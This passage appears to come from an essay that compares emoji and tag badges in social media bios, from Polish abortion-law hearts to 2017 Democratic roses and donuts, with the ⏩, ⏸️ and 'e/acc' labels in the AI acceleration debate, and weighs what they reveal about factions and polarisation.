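The closest Polish parallel to ⏩ and ⏸️ is a pair of heart emojis. In October 2021, users reacted to new anti-abortion legislation by adding a blue heart to their bios if they agreed with it and a green one if they didn't. People who hadn't heard about the legislation wouldn't have known what the colours meant.

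These results support the claim that emoji can reveal which side people are on, at least on average across large groups. The study didn't test how readers reacted, and it recorded who followed whom only once, so it can't show whether anyone's views changed. Luxmoore and colleagues wrote that the effect on polarisation needed further research. A less careful Bocconi University news item about an earlier version of the paper described these emoji as marking who belonged and who didn't, "thus contributing to political polarization", which the study doesn't show.

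### Do people copy each other's emoji?

Li, Longinos and colleagues (2020) studied Twitter users in more than one country for *Emoji and Self-Identity in Twitter Bios*. They collected up to 200 recent tweets from each of 20,000 users with emoji in their bios and 2,000 without.

A closer comparison covered the 324 users with a rainbow in their bios and the 302 with an American flag. Only two people had both. The rainbow users tweeted more about everyday life, community and entertainment, and the flag users more about the police, the president and current affairs. Close to 40 per cent of the rainbow users' tweets were positive in tone, compared with less than 35 per cent of the flag users'. The emoji in a bio was therefore related to what its owner posted, but unlike ⏩ and ⏸️, the rainbow and the flag don't stand for opposite answers to the same question.

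Li and colleagues also looked at the users' followers, about 7.1 million accounts. Among followers of people with emoji in their bios, 32.47 per cent had emoji in their own, compared with 23.23 per cent among followers of people without. Badges may spread from user to follower, but people also tend to follow others who already resemble them, and the study can't separate the two effects.

The same problem would arise with ⏩. If its users mostly followed each other, the emoji might have helped accelerationists find one another, or a group of friends might have added it together.

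### Roses, donuts and corn

The badges American Democrats used in 2017 are a better precedent in one respect, because they appeared beside people's names and were part of a dispute. The Daily Dot published a guide to them for confused readers that August. Supporters of Bernie Sanders and the Democratic Socialists of America used a red rose, a symbol with origins in May Day marches, and their opponents responded with a wilted one.

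The donut came from a complaint by Nina Turner, who led a group that grew out of Sanders's presidential campaign. She said the Democratic National Committee had kept her and her supporters out of its headquarters and offered them donuts and water over the barricade. An account called Hillary Warned Us then asked "proud" Democrats to add a donut to their usernames. The ear of corn came from an old joke tweet about a man who insists he hasn't lost an argument while he turns into a corn cob. People used the emoji to mock centrists, or because they liked the joke.

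These badges suggested which side someone was on, but not reliably. The Daily Dot warned that anyone might be using any of them as a parody, and that people using the donut might just like donuts.

They also show that some readers judged people by their badges. One user estimated that at least a third of the accounts she had blocked belonged to the "rose emoji crowd". Another saw the donut on a white Democrat's profile as contempt for Turner, a black woman, whatever its owner had meant by it. But the first user may have blocked people for what they wrote and noticed the roses afterwards, so an experiment would be better evidence than her estimate.

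The badges can't have caused the original split, since Sanders and Hillary Clinton had fought their primary the year before, but they may have helped keep it going. People did at least choose the wilted rose and the donut to annoy the other side.

### One tag, several beliefs

Nearly all the evidence about AI concerns the written tag, "e/acc". In December 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued that the tag had joined several incompatible positions under one label "in the name of hating on the supposed other side". He thought most people who used it held one of the more reasonable positions, and he urged them to drop it and say what they believed and why.

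Verdon's position alarmed Mowshowitz most. He was convinced that Verdon expected the actions he supported to end in human extinction, and was fine with that. But Mowshowitz wrote that, according to surveys, perhaps 15 per cent of the people willing to put "e/acc" on their Twitter profiles agreed. No survey with this result has turned up, so its sample and wording are unknown.

The wording matters because people disagreed about what Verdon believed. *Unpicking Extinction*, an overview of the dispute, describes the e/acc view as giving no special preference to humans and aiming for as much intelligence in the universe as possible. A reader replied, "This isn't what Beff believes at all." One of Mowshowitz's readers passed on another person's defence, that Verdon expected markets to prevent AI from wiping people out because extinction would destroy so much value. Someone could accept that machines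 may eventually succeed humans and still be horrified by an AI that killed everyone, so the 15 per cent could refer to either view.

If the figure is roughly right, about 17 in 20 people with "e/acc" in their name did not welcome human extinction.

Some people may have assumed that badges sorted people into AI factions. In the LessWrong discussion "Do I count as e/acc for exclusion purposes?", one participant thought people wanted to exclude e/acc supporters mainly because of those supporters' attitude to extinction. denyeverywhere found this strange, and added that most commenters didn't even accept that anyone was being excluded. The alleged exclusion concerned only the Bay Area scene, and nothing suggests that anyone was turned away because of a profile badge.

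Later writers found the same mixture of beliefs. According to *what is up with eacc*, the movement seemed to combine a hope that very powerful AI would replace humanity with a belief that AI was too ordinary to be dangerous. In the LessWrong replies (*what is up with e acc*), one commenter described a camp that might support regulating some dangerous future AI but saw current proposals as a grab for power. Someone in that camp could use ⏩ now and switch to ⏸️ in a few years without changing their views.

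The tag was still informative, though probably more about whom its users opposed than about what they expected from AI. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* reports that Verdon called e/acc a framework people could adapt, not a single ideology. The Independent described it as "a deliberately fragmented philosophy" whose supporters cared far more about what they were against than what they were for.

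### Pride, enemies and a joke

There is a decent case for such labels. Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, compared them to putting one's college in a bio. In remarks quoted by Santiago Cortés, Thelot said people want to be proud of what they do and to belong to something larger and positive. That fits Verdon's reason for starting e/acc.

Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* is more critical, describing both EA and e/acc as easy ways for people to brand themselves as deep-thinking do-gooders. Bashir, the engineer who had noticed the tag spreading, said labels might help categorise people but saw no reason for every opinion to have one.

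Thelot also thought that e/acc gave its supporters a common enemy. If badges do push people apart, they probably do so through this shared opposition. Someone who joins a group partly to oppose "doomers" has a reason to keep opposing them, and a badge beside their name keeps that opposition visible to others.

But the timing doesn't clearly support this. Mowshowitz thought the hostility got much worse in the month after OpenAI's board fired Altman. The founders had been using the tag for about 18 months by then, so the firing is a more obvious cause. Still, the tag was also becoming more popular in late 2023 and may have made the fight worse. The hostility also didn't simply split people into two camps. The Independent reported that the us-against-them rhetoric had alienated some people who were building AI themselves, one of whom called e/acc a cult.

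The technology writer Mike Solana thought critics were taking e/acc far too seriously. In his response to the Forbes article that identified Verdon, he wrote that e/acc wasn't a movement, "just a funny, technologically progressive meme".

Mowshowitz found this infuriating. He answered that memes don't come with manifestos or demands that people declare a side or "put badges of loyalty into their bios". One of his readers pointed out that people who share a meme do all of those things. The reader was right, at least about badges. In 2017, Democrats put corn beside their names as a joke, though it was at someone's expense.

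If Solana was right, though, the tag reflected people's sense of humour as well as their politics. One LessWrong commenter argued that a movement lasts only if it gives its members something important to do, and that e/acc supporters had little to do except post on Twitter. Another recalled large e/acc meetups in London that had since stopped. For many supporters, membership may have consisted mostly of displaying the tag.

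### Five camps and two buttons

An analysis posted on the EA Forum suggests that two badges would be too few in any case. Its author started with about 50 Twitter accounts they considered good sources on AI, then used who followed whom to find other influential accounts, leaving out organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. The author collected about 400,000 tweets posted after 1 March 2023 from the top 740 or so accounts and had an AI system summarise each person's views. Grouping the summaries produced five main camps.

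Two of the factions seem to fit the buttons. The "High P(doom)ers", named after the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, want an immediate international moratorium and could use ⏸️. ⏩ would suit the "Frontier Capability Maximizers", who want to reach human-level AI by building ever larger systems. They do regard safety as an engineering problem to work on along the way.

The other camps are harder to place. The "Pragmatic Safety Establishment" takes catastrophic risk seriously but wants to keep improving AI while building institutions to control it. The "Open Source Democratizers" care most about who controls AI, and would regulate its uses but not the technology. The "Paradigm Skeptics" worry about the harm AI does now and doubt that current methods will lead to human-level AI, so choosing between ⏩ and ⏸️ makes little sense for them.

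A profile can show ⏩, ⏸️, both or neither, so there are only four combinations for five camps. Most people in every camp would show neither, as in Poland, where about four in five bios had no emoji.

The author chose the starting accounts by hand and used software to do the reading, so a different method might have produced four camps or eight instead of five. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, posted on LessWrong, arranged its options roughly along one line from more accelerating to more decelerating, which is closer to what the two buttons imply. But people could agree with as many options as they liked, and they seem to have supported measures they thought were good but not sufficient.

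Alliances also depend on the issue, and a reader who knew only people's badges wouldn't have predicted the two factions' joint statement against Anthropic.

The EA Forum analysis grouped people by what they had written, not by their badges, so it could serve as the independent measure that research on ⏩ lacks. Someone with the same list of 740 accounts could count how many have ⏩, ⏸️ or "e/acc" in their names or bios, and check which camps those people belong to. The count would also show whether more than a few of them use a badge at all.
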